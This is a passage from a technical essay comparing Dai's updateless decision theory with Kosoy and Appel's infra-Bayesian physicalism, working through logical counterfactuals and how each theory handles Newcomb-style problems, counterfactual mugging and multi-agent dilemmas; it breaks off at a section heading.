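Both versions of the theory make the town's existence depend partly on what the agent knows. Suppose two agents have the loss that rewards running the happy town, agree about physics, and have not built the computer. The first leaves the result of the election open. The second has proved that candidate 1 must win, and its hypotheses include this fact. For the first agent, α can be {0, 1}, and the worst-case loss is 1. For the second, candidate 0 doesn't win in any physical state it considers, so α is always {1} and the loss is 0. Only the first agent therefore has a reason to build the computer.

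They disagree because the bridge transform treats any mathematical fact that is certain under a hypothesis as manifest. Which facts are manifest then seems to be partly a matter of opinion, even though the theory is meant to give no observer a special position.

Kosoy and Appel reply that the second agent's memory has made the result manifest for everyone, but they have not yet proved a theorem to support this. They think a theorem would matter for AI, because an AI and its user might have the same loss function and still want different things if they disagreed about which computations are running.

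The reply is weaker if the second agent found a shortcut, such as a proof that the election rules favour candidate 1, without working out anything about the lives of the townspeople. The designers can demand more, for instance by requiring α to settle the state of the town on every day of the century. The agent would then need much more knowledge before the town counted as realized, but if it had that knowledge, it would again see no need for the computer.

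Ogren sees an advantage in this connection between knowing and running. Some researchers worry about "mindcrime", in which an AI harms simulated people in the course of its own reasoning. An agent with a suitable loss would avoid simulating a miserable town in detail, even in its own reasoning. It could still use rough methods to rule out some outcomes for the town without settling on one. Ogren warns that avoiding mindcrime might stop the agent from learning. One remedy would be to let the agent ignore what happens on a single trusted computer, but simulated people on that computer would then have no protection.

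The infra-Bayesian physicalist agent values running the town only while it is uncertain what the town program would return, which also narrows the gap between the two theories. If the agent knows every mathematical fact that doesn't depend on its own choices, each of its hypotheses allows only one candidate to win the election, so the town is realized in every universe it considers, including an empty one. It then has no reason to build the computer, and neither does Dai's agent when the town program is on its list. Kosoy and Appel don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their result about facts that are certain under a hypothesis.

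A defender could again answer that the agent's stored knowledge makes the town realized. But that knowledge might contain only general rules, as the table of patterns in the Game of Life does, and many people who want the town to exist would say that someone still has to run the computation.

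## What would happen if the agent chose otherwise

To choose between options, an agent has to compare what would happen under each. For an agent that is a program, all but one are mathematically impossible. Suppose S returns "give $100" on the input "heads" in counterfactual mugging. This follows from S's source code, so the statement "S returns 'refuse' on 'heads'" is false in the same way as "7 is even". In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks what the consequences are if S returns one output "instead of" another. An answer has to specify what else would be true if a false mathematical statement were true. Such claims are called logical counterfactuals, and Dai's probabilities P_Y depend on them for every output Y that S doesn't return.

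### Why probability and logic don't supply the answer

The obvious definition of P_Y is the conditional probability of each set of execution histories given that S returns Y. If the agent is certain that it won't return Y, this is undefined, because it requires dividing by the probability that S returns Y, which is zero.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows that leaving the agent slightly unsure of its own choice doesn't solve this. In its example, an agent will almost certainly take a poor action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, its hardware is probably damaged, and it should pay a large sum to have itself reset. The calculation therefore makes the best action look bad because of what would actually cause the agent to take it, which has nothing to do with the action's merits.

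Logic causes a different problem. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so an agent that won't take an action can prove anything about what would happen if it did. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", and takes the $5 if it finds one. Taking the $5 then makes the sentence true. The first half is true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because it doesn't take the $10.

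Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent of this design can find the proof. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The reasoning in the last paragraph shows that this conditional is provable for the sentence about $5 and $10, so the agent can prove that sentence without being deceived or making a logical error.

### Searching for the best provable outcome

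Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that avoids this problem. The environment is a program E that returns an outcome, and the agent is a program A that returns a policy. The algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the policies. It returns the first policy π for which standard arithmetic proves "if A returns π, then E returns this outcome". With $5 and $10 on offer, it first looks for a policy that yields $10, proves that taking the $10 does, and takes it.

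If arithmetic is consistent, the fact that A won't take the $5 doesn't allow the algorithm to prove "if A returns 'take $5', then E returns $10" instead. If it did prove this, it would return "take $5", and a false statement about A would be provable in arithmetic. Whenever the algorithm acts on a conditional, it makes the "if" part true, so it gets the outcome stated in the conditional.

This protection works only if the algorithm is evaluating its own options. Soares and Fallenstein also apply the algorithm to a program that always returns "low", in an environment where "high", "medium" and "low" lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. It is easy to prove in arithmetic that this program doesn't return "medium", and therefore that "medium" would lead to the outcome worth 3. If the search considers "medium" before "high", it selects "medium" as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether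 it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose "high", and compare the program to a rock with the word "Low" written on it.

The method also requires a halting oracle to determine whether a proof exists. It needs a proof that a policy leads to a definite outcome, so it can't handle a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. A version that maximised expected utility would have to condition on A returning π, which would again have probability zero for some policies. Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals exists.

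### Changing the output of a function

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) instead treats the agent's choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which other things in the world may also depend on. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor's model of an agent gives the same answer as the agent.

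A functional decision theorist draws a diagram with a node for the function's output, F, and arrows from it to everything that depends on it. To evaluate an action a, the agent sets F to a and follows the arrows. In the simplified notation of Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, the expected utility of a is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(F = a)) · U(o)

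The sum runs over outcomes o, and Cr is the agent's degree of belief. The "do" means that the agent sets the value of F directly instead of learning it. Setting F gives the agent no evidence about what would normally cause that output, so damage from cosmic rays no longer counts against the best action.

The difficulty is deciding where the arrows go. Soares and Fallenstein had already considered such a diagram, and pointed out that the agent would have to recognize its own algorithm even if an opponent had written it in another programming language. The agent would also need the right arrows for an opponent who copies its choice 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. They knew of no general method for drawing such a diagram from a detailed description of the physical world.

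Barnett objects that if the arrows represent logical consequences, the problem of false conditionals returns. Setting F to an output it doesn't have is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that a bad action has an excellent outcome. Barnett reports that Yudkowsky and Soares consider this problem "technical rather than philosophical", because people can generally reason about mathematical claims whose truth they don't know. Barnett partly accepts this, since causal decision theory also works without an agreed analysis of causation.

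Barnett instead asks what would happen if the agent had a different decision procedure, a supposition that is false but not contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly reject this question in favour of "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" To get the right answer from Barnett's question when the agent faces its twin, we have to add that the twin's procedure changes too, so we still need to know which things vary with the choice.

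### A counterfactual as part of a belief

In Kosoy's approach, the agent never rules out any of its own outputs. On AXRP, she says that infra-Bayesianism "already gives you some notion of logical counterfactuals", which infra-Bayesian physicalism then uses. A hypothesis contains some distributions in which G certainly returns "take $5" and others in which G certainly returns "take $10". To suppose that G returns "take $10", the agent keeps only the contributions that give every other output a probability of zero. It can do this without dividing by anything or contradicting its own beliefs.

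The method fails if the agent is already certain of its choice. Let the loss be the number of dollars by which the agent falls short of $10, and suppose that its hypothesis contains only the distribution in which it takes the $5, together with every smaller contribution. Then the only contribution compatible with "take $10" has zero mass, so its expected loss is 0. Kosoy calls this result "Nirvana". The agent would take the $10, which is the right choice, but it would rate burning the money equally well if that were another option it was certain not to take. The hypothesis therefore has to leave the agent's outputs open, as the bridge transform also requires.

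The full procedure for evaluating a policy π has four steps:

1. Start from the agent's total belief about pairs (y, α), the average of its transformed hypotheses with prior weights ζ.
2. Find the set C^π of pairs that are consistent with the agent following π.
3. Keep only the contributions in the belief that put all their mass on C^π.
4. Take the highest expected loss among them.

Kosoy and Appel write this as

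L_pol(π, ζ) = (Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) ∩ ⊤_{C^π})(L)

Here Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) is the belief from step 1, and ⊤_{C^π} is the set of all contributions whose mass lies entirely on C^π. Applying their intersection to the loss function L means taking the worst case. The agent should follow a policy with the lowest L_pol.

In McAllister's formula for the updateless agent, the mathematical intuition M has to supply a separate probability distribution for each policy f. Kosoy and Appel's formula uses the same belief for every policy, and the policy only determines which part of that belief counts.

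### Which outputs a policy controls

Step 2 depends on what it means for a pair (y, α) to be consistent with a policy. Under the naive definition, G must return π(h) in y for every history h. Kosoy and Appel liken this to updateless decision theory, in which a policy fixes S's output on every input, no matter who runs S or why. They reject the naive definition because it makes the agent responsible for copies of itself that have fake memories.

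Suppose a disease responds to either drug A or drug B, and the agent gives each possibility weight one half. Before it treats a patient, it can run a free and perfectly reliable test on two successive days. Giving the wrong drug loses 1 point. But in the world where B works, someone also runs G on an invented record in which A passed the test on both days, and does 3 points of damage if G answers "A". Nobody in that world runs G on a record that covers only the first day and shows A passing.

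| Policy | Average loss, naive definition | Average loss, fair definition |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 | (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 |
| Always give B | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | (1 + 3)/2 = 2 |

Under the naive definition, the policy also determines how G responds to the invented record. An agent that follows the test treats every patient correctly but triggers the damage. The agent does better if it always gives B, so it ignores a perfect test.

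Kosoy and Appel's "fair" definition requires G to follow π only on histories where α settles that G takes the recorded action at every earlier step, and where any results the agent's computer reports are correct according to y. In the example, nothing in the world where B works depends on what G would do after a first day on which A passed. That step isn't realized, so the policy doesn't control G's answer to the invented record. Because the answer remains open, the worst case is that G answers "A". The 3 points then count against both policies, so the agent now follows the test.

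Every pair consistent with a policy under the naive definition is also consistent with it under the fair one. Switching to the fair definition can therefore never lower a policy's calculated loss, though it can change which policy has the lowest. If the hypothesis about the invented record is correct, the naive agent does better, because it prevents the damage. Kosoy and Appel accept this disadvantage so that the agent can learn. Whatever an agent might learn from experience, there could be a world in which someone fabricates that experience and punishes the agent for acting on it. An agent that takes all such worlds into account may never be able to rely on its memory. The condition about the computer has the same purpose, since an agent can't learn from calculations if it must also plan for histories in which the computer gives wrong answers.

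Daniel Filan asked on AXRP whether sleep or general anaesthesia would break the required chain of earlier steps. Kosoy replied that it wouldn't, because a history consists only of actions and observations and continues from the same point when the agent wakes up. The chain does break if the history contains an action that the agent wouldn't have taken. For instance, an agent that chooses left or right twice has eight policies, because it needs a first choice and a second choice after each possible first one. All eight are different under the naive definition, but the fair definition leaves only four different cases, since it makes no difference what a policy that starts with "left" prescribes after "right".

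The fair definition doesn't protect against every fake memory. If someone adds one false observation to the end of a genuine history, all the earlier steps are realized, so the policy still controls what G does next. This is why the invented record in the example had to cover two days.

Kosoy and Appel call the fair definition tentative. The only result they prove in its favour is that it ignores what a policy prescribes after actions that the policy itself rules out. On AXRP, Kosoy describes a kind of guarantee she expects such agents to have. If an experiment causes no loss and reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent should lose no more than if it had known this from the start. The 2021 article doesn't prove any guarantee of this kind. The choice of definition also matters outside learning theory, because the fair definition changes the answers to some of the puzzles that updateless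 decision theory was invented for.

### Newcomb's problem in both theories

Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. One can write this as a world program in the style of Dai's program for counterfactual mugging. The program starts with a balance of zero and runs a prediction routine on S and the input "boxes". If the routine returns "one", the program adds $1,000,000. It then calls S on "boxes", and adds $1,000 if S returns "both".

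To find the expected utility of each choice, S needs to know how the routine's result would vary with its own output:

| What the mathematical intuition concludes | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The routine matches S with probability 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The routine returns "one" with probability p, whatever S returns | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |

S takes one box in the first row and both in the second. The world program and the utility function are the same in both rows, so they don't determine S's choice without the mathematical intuition. S has to deduce the link between its choice and the prediction from the routine's code. This is easy if the routine runs S. If the routine is a statistical model of programs like S, the intuition has to derive the figure of 0.99 from the routine's code, and Dai doesn't explain how.

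For Kosoy and Appel's agent, the relevant programs are G on its first input, where the agent chooses, and G on the histories in which the agent has seen how much money it got. The hypothesis leaves the choice open. If G returns "one", the agent sees $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and nothing with probability 0.01. If G returns "both", it sees $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,001,000 with probability 0.01. The loss is defined as the shortfall from $1,001,000.

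Kosoy and Appel prove that their procedure gives the ordinary expected loss when the agent is selfish and what it observes depends only on what it has done and seen so far. The expected loss is therefore 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 for taking one box and 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

This hypothesis contains the link between choice and prediction from the beginning, as two probability distributions over amounts of money. It doesn't specify how the predictor works, or even that the prediction comes first. It would also describe a machine that waits for the agent to choose and then fills the box. Kosoy thinks it's an advantage to be able to leave out how the predictor works. She argues on AXRP that an agent can't contain a complete model of a predictor that simulates the agent, so a theory that requires such a model will have trouble with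 Newcomb's problem.

### Whether the problem has only moved

One can object that Kosoy and Appel have moved the problem of logical counterfactuals into the hypothesis without solving it. If G in fact returns "one", the distribution for "both" describes what would happen if a false mathematical statement were true. Dai's mathematical intuition has to work out this distribution, whereas Kosoy and Appel's procedure takes it as given.

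The objection is stronger when the predictor uses a different program. Suppose it runs Q, a rewritten version of G that always gives the same answer, and fills the box if Q returns "one". G and Q are separate programs, so there are four computational universes. If the hypothesis allows all four, then whatever G returns, the worst case is that Q returns "both" and the box is empty. Taking one box then yields nothing and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes both. If the hypothesis includes the fact that G and Q always agree, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes one.

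The right choice therefore depends on knowing that the two programs agree. An agent using Dai's mathematical intuition would have to discover this from the code, and a functional decision theorist would have to represent it with arrows, but the bridge transform provides no way to discover it.

The best reply is Kosoy's answer to Filan, that the agent can learn the correct link from experience. Suppose the agent plays Newcomb's game 20 times. Each round gives G a different history as input, so the agent can take one box in ten rounds and both in the other ten. Suppose the closed box is full whenever the agent takes it alone and empty whenever the agent takes both. These results have a probability of about 0.82 if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, but only about one in a million if a coin toss decides whether to fill the box. The agent can therefore learn the link without knowing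 how the predictor works and without deriving anything from a contradiction. It could also gather evidence that G and Q agree by running Q on its computer.

This is an advance because it replaces an obscure question about logic with one about which regularities fit the evidence. But the evidence only concerns outputs that G actually gives. A third hypothesis is that the predictor filled the boxes according to a fixed list that happened to match the agent's choices. This hypothesis fits all 20 rounds, and it implies that the agent would have earned $1,000 more by taking both boxes in each of the ten rounds in which it took only one. Nothing the agent saw in those rounds can refute this. The agent gives the hypothesis little weight only because a list of 20 arbitrary entries takes about 20 bits to describe, which reduces the hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of about a million.

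A preference for simple hypotheses therefore supplies much of what Dai left to the mathematical intuition. This seems reasonable, since scientists also prefer a simple law to a long list of coincidences. Kosoy and Appel have replaced the rule for reasoning from a false mathematical statement, but the agent still needs information about what would follow from one, which it gets from its prior and its experience. This is hardest when the agent plays Newcomb's game only once, against a predictor whose code it can read but whose record it has never seen. It then has to find the link between its choice and the prediction by understanding the code, as Dai's theory requires in every case.

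## Decision problems on which the two theories agree and differ

A theory for agents inside their worlds should still recommend the usual choices to an agent that really is separate from its world. Kosoy and Appel prove two theorems to this effect for selfish agents. For cases the theorems don't cover, there are only informal arguments, mostly Kosoy's, about what a physicalist agent would do. Verdicts about Dai's agent are also informal, because they assume that its mathematical intuition finds the right links between its policy and the rest of the world.

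### What Kosoy and Appel prove

The first theorem is about causal environments. The only programs are G on each possible history, so a computational universe is a policy, and the physical states are complete lives. An environment is causal if every life d has a fixed weight w(d) such that d has probability w(d) under any policy that prescribes all the actions in d, and probability 0 under any other policy.

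Newcomb's problem with the 99 per cent predictor meets this condition. The two lives in which the agent takes one box have weights 0.99 and 0.01, and so do the two in which it takes both. Each policy therefore selects two lives whose weights add to 1. The problem counts as causal even though the prediction matches the choice, because the agent chooses before it observes anything.

Let W be a set of causal environments and ℓ(d) the agent's ordinary loss for the life d. The hypothesis leaves the policy completely open and uses W to predict what follows from each policy. With the selfish loss constructed from ℓ and the fair definition of consistency, the physicalist loss of a policy π is

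L_pol(π) = max over e in W of Σ P_e(d | π) · ℓ(d)

The right-hand side is the ordinary worst-case expected loss. If W contains a single environment, it is the plain expected loss.

The proof relies on a life being compatible with every policy that prescribes its actions. The bridge transform allows α to be this whole set of policies or any smaller set that contains the true one. With the whole set, the universe runs G only along that one life, and the selfish loss is ℓ(d). With a smaller set, the universe also runs G on other histories. This can't raise the selfish loss, because it is the loss of the best-off copy, so the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss ℓ(d).

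The second theorem adds a computer on which the agent can run other programs. The agent may be unsure of these programs' outputs, and what happens to it may depend on them. But its beliefs about the outputs must not vary with its policy, and every policy must remain possible whatever the outputs are. Kosoy and Appel call this a "no entanglement" assumption. The bridge transform may then not determine how many of the other programs are running, but this doesn't affect a selfish loss, and the physicalist loss again equals the ordinary one.

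Both theorems also require that the hypothesis never predict a false report from the computer. The second theorem does not apply if the agent uses the computer to run G on an invented history. A physicalist agent should then expect to find itself inside that run, something an ordinary agent would never consider.

Dai's agent makes the same choices in these environments if its intuition supplies the right probabilities. Suppose W contains one environment, the intuition gives each life d the probability P_e(d | π), and the utility of d is −ℓ(d). Then Dai's formula for the expected utility of a policy is the formula above with the sign reversed.

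Counterfactual mugging is not causal. With a reliable predictor, the life in which the coin lands tails and the agent receives $10,000 has probability one half if the agent's policy is to pay on heads, and zero if its policy is to refuse. Both policies prescribe the same actions in that life, so no single weight can equal its probability under both.

### Seeing the money first

The older infra-Bayesian theory, which has no bridge transform, covers a wider class of problems that Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausal. In these problems, the agent's outcome may depend on what it would do in a situation it isn't in, as long as that situation had some chance of arising. Counterfactual mugging is one such problem, because the coin could have landed heads. According to Kosoy, agents using the older theory provably approach the best possible reward if they face such a problem repeatedly. *formalizing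 newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism* gives exact versions of several of these repeated problems, including counterfactual mugging and Newcomb's problem with a transparent box.

In the transparent problem, the agent can see whether the first box is full before it chooses. Omega puts $1,000,000 in that box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. The second box always holds $1,000.

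| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | What Omega does | The agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Either | Fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Leaves it empty | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Leaves it empty | $1,000 |

Dai's agent compares complete policies before taking its observation into account, so it chooses a policy from the first row. When it sees the full box, it leaves the $1,000 behind. An agent that updates on what it sees would take the $1,000 too, so a reliable predictor never shows it a full box.

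Kosoy at first thought that we shouldn't expect a learning agent to get the million. If an agent's policy is to take both boxes when it sees a full one, its hypothesis about Omega implies that it will never see a full one. If it does see one, the hypothesis is false, and the agent should discard it and act on its remaining hypotheses. Kosoy calls an agent "too updateless" if it keeps following the best policy for a refuted hypothesis.

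A small error rate removes this difficulty. If Omega is wrong 1 per cent of the time, even an agent that always takes both boxes will sometimes see a full box, so the problem is pseudocausal. An agent that takes one box when it is full and both when it is empty receives $990,010 on average, while an agent that always takes both receives an average of $11,000.

Kosoy soon corrected the first view for physicalist agents. If Omega offers the transparent problem repeatedly, a physicalist agent would take one box even when Omega never errs. This verdict is informal, but the fair definition of consistency explains it. Under that definition, a policy controls G's response to a history if all the earlier actions in that history are realized. Omega asks what G would do if it saw a full box after the rounds it has really played. Only that last observation may be false, so the earlier actions are all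 realized and the policy controls the answer. Every computational universe consistent with the policy therefore has a full box if the policy is to take one box, and an empty box if it is to take both.

The agent gets the million in this problem because the fair definition does not guard against a single false observation at the end of a genuine history. The same property looked like a weakness in the case of fake memories.

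### Two buttons and a green light

Kosoy also gave two problems on which the theories still differ. In the first, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays the ordinary Newcomb game with opaque boxes. Omega fills the first box only if the agent would take one box after pressing A and also after pressing B. The agent may not randomize.

Dai's agent adopts a policy of taking one box after either button and gets $1,000,000. Suppose a physicalist agent considers policies that start with A. A history that starts with B contains an action that these policies rule out, so they don't control what G does after it. If the hypothesis leaves that response open, the worst case is that G would take both boxes after pressing B, and Omega leaves the box empty:

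| After pressing A | If the policy also sets "one box" after B | If the response after B stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The physicalist agent therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Starting with B doesn't help, because that leaves the response after A open. In Kosoy's words, the agent regards the version of itself that pressed the other button as "not really me".

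Kosoy says only that the agent *might* take both boxes, because the choice depends on the agent's hypothesis. If the hypothesis included the fact that G's code ignores the button when it chooses boxes, taking one box after A would imply taking one box after B, and the agent would take one box.

In the second problem, the agent sees a green or a red light, presses A or B, and then plays Newcomb's game. Omega fills the first box if the agent would take one box after seeing green and pressing A, or if it would do so after seeing green and pressing B, but the light is always red.

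The best policy is to take one box after green and both after red. Omega then fills the box because the agent would take only one after green. The agent never sees green, so it takes both boxes and collects $1,001,000. Dai's agent follows this policy. A physicalist agent might take both boxes after either colour and get $1,000.

The result depends on the button press. Omega doesn't need to know which button G would press after a green light, and nothing else in the world depends on it, so that step isn't realized. The policy therefore doesn't control the later choice of boxes. If Omega asked what the agent would do after seeing green, with no button press in between, the false light would be the last entry in the history. The policy would then control the response, and the physicalist agent could collect the $1,001,000 too.

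Kosoy defends these losses as a consequence of learning. An agent that remembers a green light in a world where the light is always red has reason to doubt everything it believed about that world. Kosoy suspects, but hasn't proved, that no learning agent could do well on all such problems. One can also construct a problem that rewards almost any peculiarity, such as choosing the first option in alphabetical order, so every theory needs a standard for which problems count. A critic in the same discussion replied that learning agents should learn to solve such problems despite the difficulty.

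The defence works better for the light than for the buttons. A green light would be evidence that the agent is wrong about the world, whereas either button is available to it from the start. If the agent meant to press A and finds that it has pressed B, it has learned something surprising about itself, but it has no obvious reason to abandon its beliefs about Omega.

### Counterfactual mugging and the simulated copy

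Dai's agent pays in counterfactual mugging, and so does the older kind of infra-Bayesian agent. On AXRP, Kosoy says that agents following the classical theories would commit in advance to paying if they could, but have no way to do it on their own afterwards.

If Omega predicts a selfish physicalist agent's choice by running G on the input "heads", the universe runs G on "heads" even when the coin lands tails. The agent counts whatever it experiences in any run of its code, so the simulated copy's loss can enter its own loss. Kosoy and Appel call this an artefact, and it is why their agreement theorems don't extend to pseudocausal environments.

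Return to the stakes of $100 and $10,000, with a starting balance of $100, and define the loss as the shortfall from $10,100. Suppose that Omega runs the simulation only on tails and that the simulated copy's life ends with its choice:

| Coin and policy | Loss of the real copy | Loss of the simulated copy | Loss of the best-off copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, pays | 10,100 | – | 10,100 |
| Heads, refuses | 10,000 | – | 10,000 |
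| Tails, pays | 0 | 10,100 | 0 |
| Tails, refuses | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Kosoy and Appel's selfish loss considers only the best-off copy, so the simulated copy does not change the decision. The agent pays, because paying has an average loss of 5,050 and refusing has one of 10,000. If the designers had used the conservative bridge transform and made the agent care about its worst-off copy, paying would have a loss of 10,100 whichever way the coin fell, and the agent would refuse in order to spare a simulated copy the loss of $100.

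Caring about the best-off copy can also go wrong. Suppose Omega offers the transparent Newcomb problem once and makes its prediction by showing a full box to a simulated copy of the agent. If the copy takes both boxes and its life ends there, it has lived a life in which it got $1,001,000. A selfish agent that counts this life has a loss of 0, even though its real copy finds an empty box and leaves with $1,000. By its own standards, the agent does better by taking both boxes than by taking one.

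Kosoy and Appel sketch two remedies. One is to assume that Omega switches off its simulations before the copies' lives end. The selfish loss then counts the part of a life that nobody runs as going as badly as possible, so a simulated copy will usually not be the best-off one. Repetition helps because a copy that Omega switches off after one round misses all the later ones, though the final round remains a problem.

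Kosoy and Appel's other remedy is an unselfish loss that counts only the copies in "baseline reality". An agent that cares about the money Omega actually hands over would not value simulated money. But if Omega simulated the room, the boxes and the money in full detail, the theory would treat that simulation as equal to the real transaction. Kosoy and Appel left both remedies for later work.

### Programs that look for themselves

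An agent needs its own source code to find itself in a world program or a physical hypothesis. It can get this code by quining, in which the program contains a template of its text with one gap and fills the gap with a copy of the template. The agent can then look for the places where the world depends on that text. In *Identity and quining in UDT*, an early forum post, Kosoy argued that an agent that identifies itself only in this way can lose money.

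In the anti-Newcomb problem, Omega ignores the actual player and simulates what an updateless agent would do in the player's place. It fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. To an updateless player this looks like Newcomb's problem, because its own code runs in the simulation. It therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A player that follows causal decision theory, which considers only what an act brings about, takes both and gets $1,001,000. An updateless agent would therefore rewrite itself before the game if it could. A physicalist agent is in the same position if the code that Omega simulates is G.

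Kosoy's solution was to have the agent identify itself by its origin. The agent asks which program its precursor (its programmer or an earlier version of itself) should have produced. Omega simulates an updateless agent whatever the precursor does, so the box is full, and the precursor should produce a program that takes both boxes.

One reader replied that Omega can use this trick against any theory, for example by simulating an agent that follows Kosoy's new one. The precursor can't change what Omega simulates, so Kosoy expected an agent following the new theory to take both boxes and find $1,000. The reader thought that an agent following a correct theory should take one box and get the million. Kosoy answered that the test of a theory is whether a rational precursor would build an agent that follows it. The contents of the box are already settled, so no other agent would get more.

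Dai also worried that a successor with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and discover what it actually produced. The successor would then have to reason about what would follow if the precursor had produced something else, which it knows to be false. Identifying the agent by its origin therefore doesn't avoid the problem of logical counterfactuals.

The anti-Newcomb problem reminded Dai of a dilemma he had posed in August 2009, within a week of publishing updateless decision theory. Omega has built two AIs that follow Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which is closely related to Dai's. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. You design a third AI, and Omega shows its source code to the other two. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither knows which opponent it faces. If both cooperate,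 each gets 5. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

Suppose you submit an AI that follows causal decision theory and always defects. Each of Omega's AIs is equally likely to face yours or Omega's other AI, which reasons the same way it does. It expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and your AI gets 6. If you had submitted another timeless agent, all three would have cooperated and yours would have got 5.

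Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a whole population among the open problems of the updateless approach. Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, discusses a tournament with one causal agent and 99 agents that follow "logical" decision theories, the family that includes Dai's. With Dai's payoffs, and each agent playing every other once, the causal agent scores 99 × 6 = 594. Each logical agent scores 98 × 5 = 490, but would score only 99 if all the logical agents defected.

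Yudkowsky replies that the tournament is unfair to the logical agents, because each faces 98 opponents that mirror its choice and the causal agent faces none. He adds that a slightly different logical agent, whose choice didn't mirror the others', would do as well as the causal agent in the tournament and better in Newcomb's problem. But he concedes that examples of this kind refute the general claim that logical agents do better on every problem that a causal agent would consider fair, and on other problems too.

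A physicalist agent's choice in Dai's game again depends on its hypothesis. If the hypothesis links G's output to the other AIs' outputs, the agent does the same calculation as Omega's AIs and cooperates. If the hypothesis leaves their outputs open, the worst case is that they defect. Cooperating then yields 0 and defecting yields 1, so the agent defects.

Kosoy later suggested that the freedom in quining might rescue both theories. Many different programs can implement the same theory, each looking for its own text. For example, adding an unused line to S gives a program S′ that looks for S′. In the anti-Newcomb problem or the three-player dilemma, one such program may lose to a causal agent while another does as well as the causal agent. The theory would then recommend several policies instead of one.

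In the anti-Newcomb problem, S′ gets $1,001,000 if Omega simulates S and S′ treats S as unrelated to itself. Dai's mathematical intuition might well link the two outputs, since an unused line of code makes no difference. A physicalist hypothesis can leave them unlinked. But an agent that fails to recognize a slightly altered copy of itself will also take both boxes when an honest predictor uses such a copy to predict it, and will find the first box empty. Treating the others as unrelated also fails in the three-player game if all three programs do it, because they all defect and get 1 instead of 5. Yudkowsky similarly told Dai in 2009 that if every small group defects because it is small, the groups are all reasoning alike and form one large group.

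Kosoy has since sketched a theory of "infra-Bayesian haggling", in which learning agents begin by demanding their best possible result and gradually lower their demands until some of them can guarantee what they demand. Three identical hagglers in Dai's game would all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it may defect while they cooperate, and if all three lower their demands at very different speeds, all may defect. A causal agent could therefore switch to some form of haggling without doing worse. These are conjectures, and Kosoy withdrew some earlier claims about haggling while explaining them.

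On this view the outcome depends on the agents' priors, and Kosoy argues that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Any sensible agent swerves if its opponent is a rock, which cannot swerve. Two copies of an ideal agent would have to share the advantage equally, for instance by tossing a coin, so the rock does better against the ideal agent than the ideal agent does against itself. Dai found the haggling results plausible if the mathematics works out, but would be dissatisfied if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary.

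## Uncertainty about mathematics, and learning it

Both theories start from an agent that already has beliefs about mathematics. In Dai's theory, these are the probabilities P_Y that the mathematical intuition assigns to execution histories. In Kosoy and Appel's, they are imprecise beliefs over Γ, the set of computational universes. A real agent would have to get such beliefs from somewhere and improve them by calculating. But if the agent is meant to choose by the beliefs it started with, it is unclear how it can use the improved ones.

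### One probability or a set of them

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd. An agent with Dai's kind of belief assigns this a single probability, say 0.5, and will pay up to 50 cents for the ticket. An agent whose imprecise belief allows every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 judges the ticket by the worst case and pays at most 40 cents. It would also pay at most 40 cents for a ticket on "even", but up to $1 for both tickets together, because one of the two must win.

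Ordinary probability theory can't describe either agent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using the claim that this digit is a 7. If the claim is true, then in classical logic "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because a true statement is implied by every statement. By the laws of probability, a statement can't be more probable than something it implies. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

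Kosoy and Appel avoid this because Γ includes mathematically impossible computational universes. A computational universe assigns outputs to programs, and those outputs don't have to be consistent with each other. The drawback is that the agent knows no connection between two programs unless its hypothesis includes it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai left the whole problem to the mathematical intuition and used expected utility only as a placeholder.

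### What logical induction supplied

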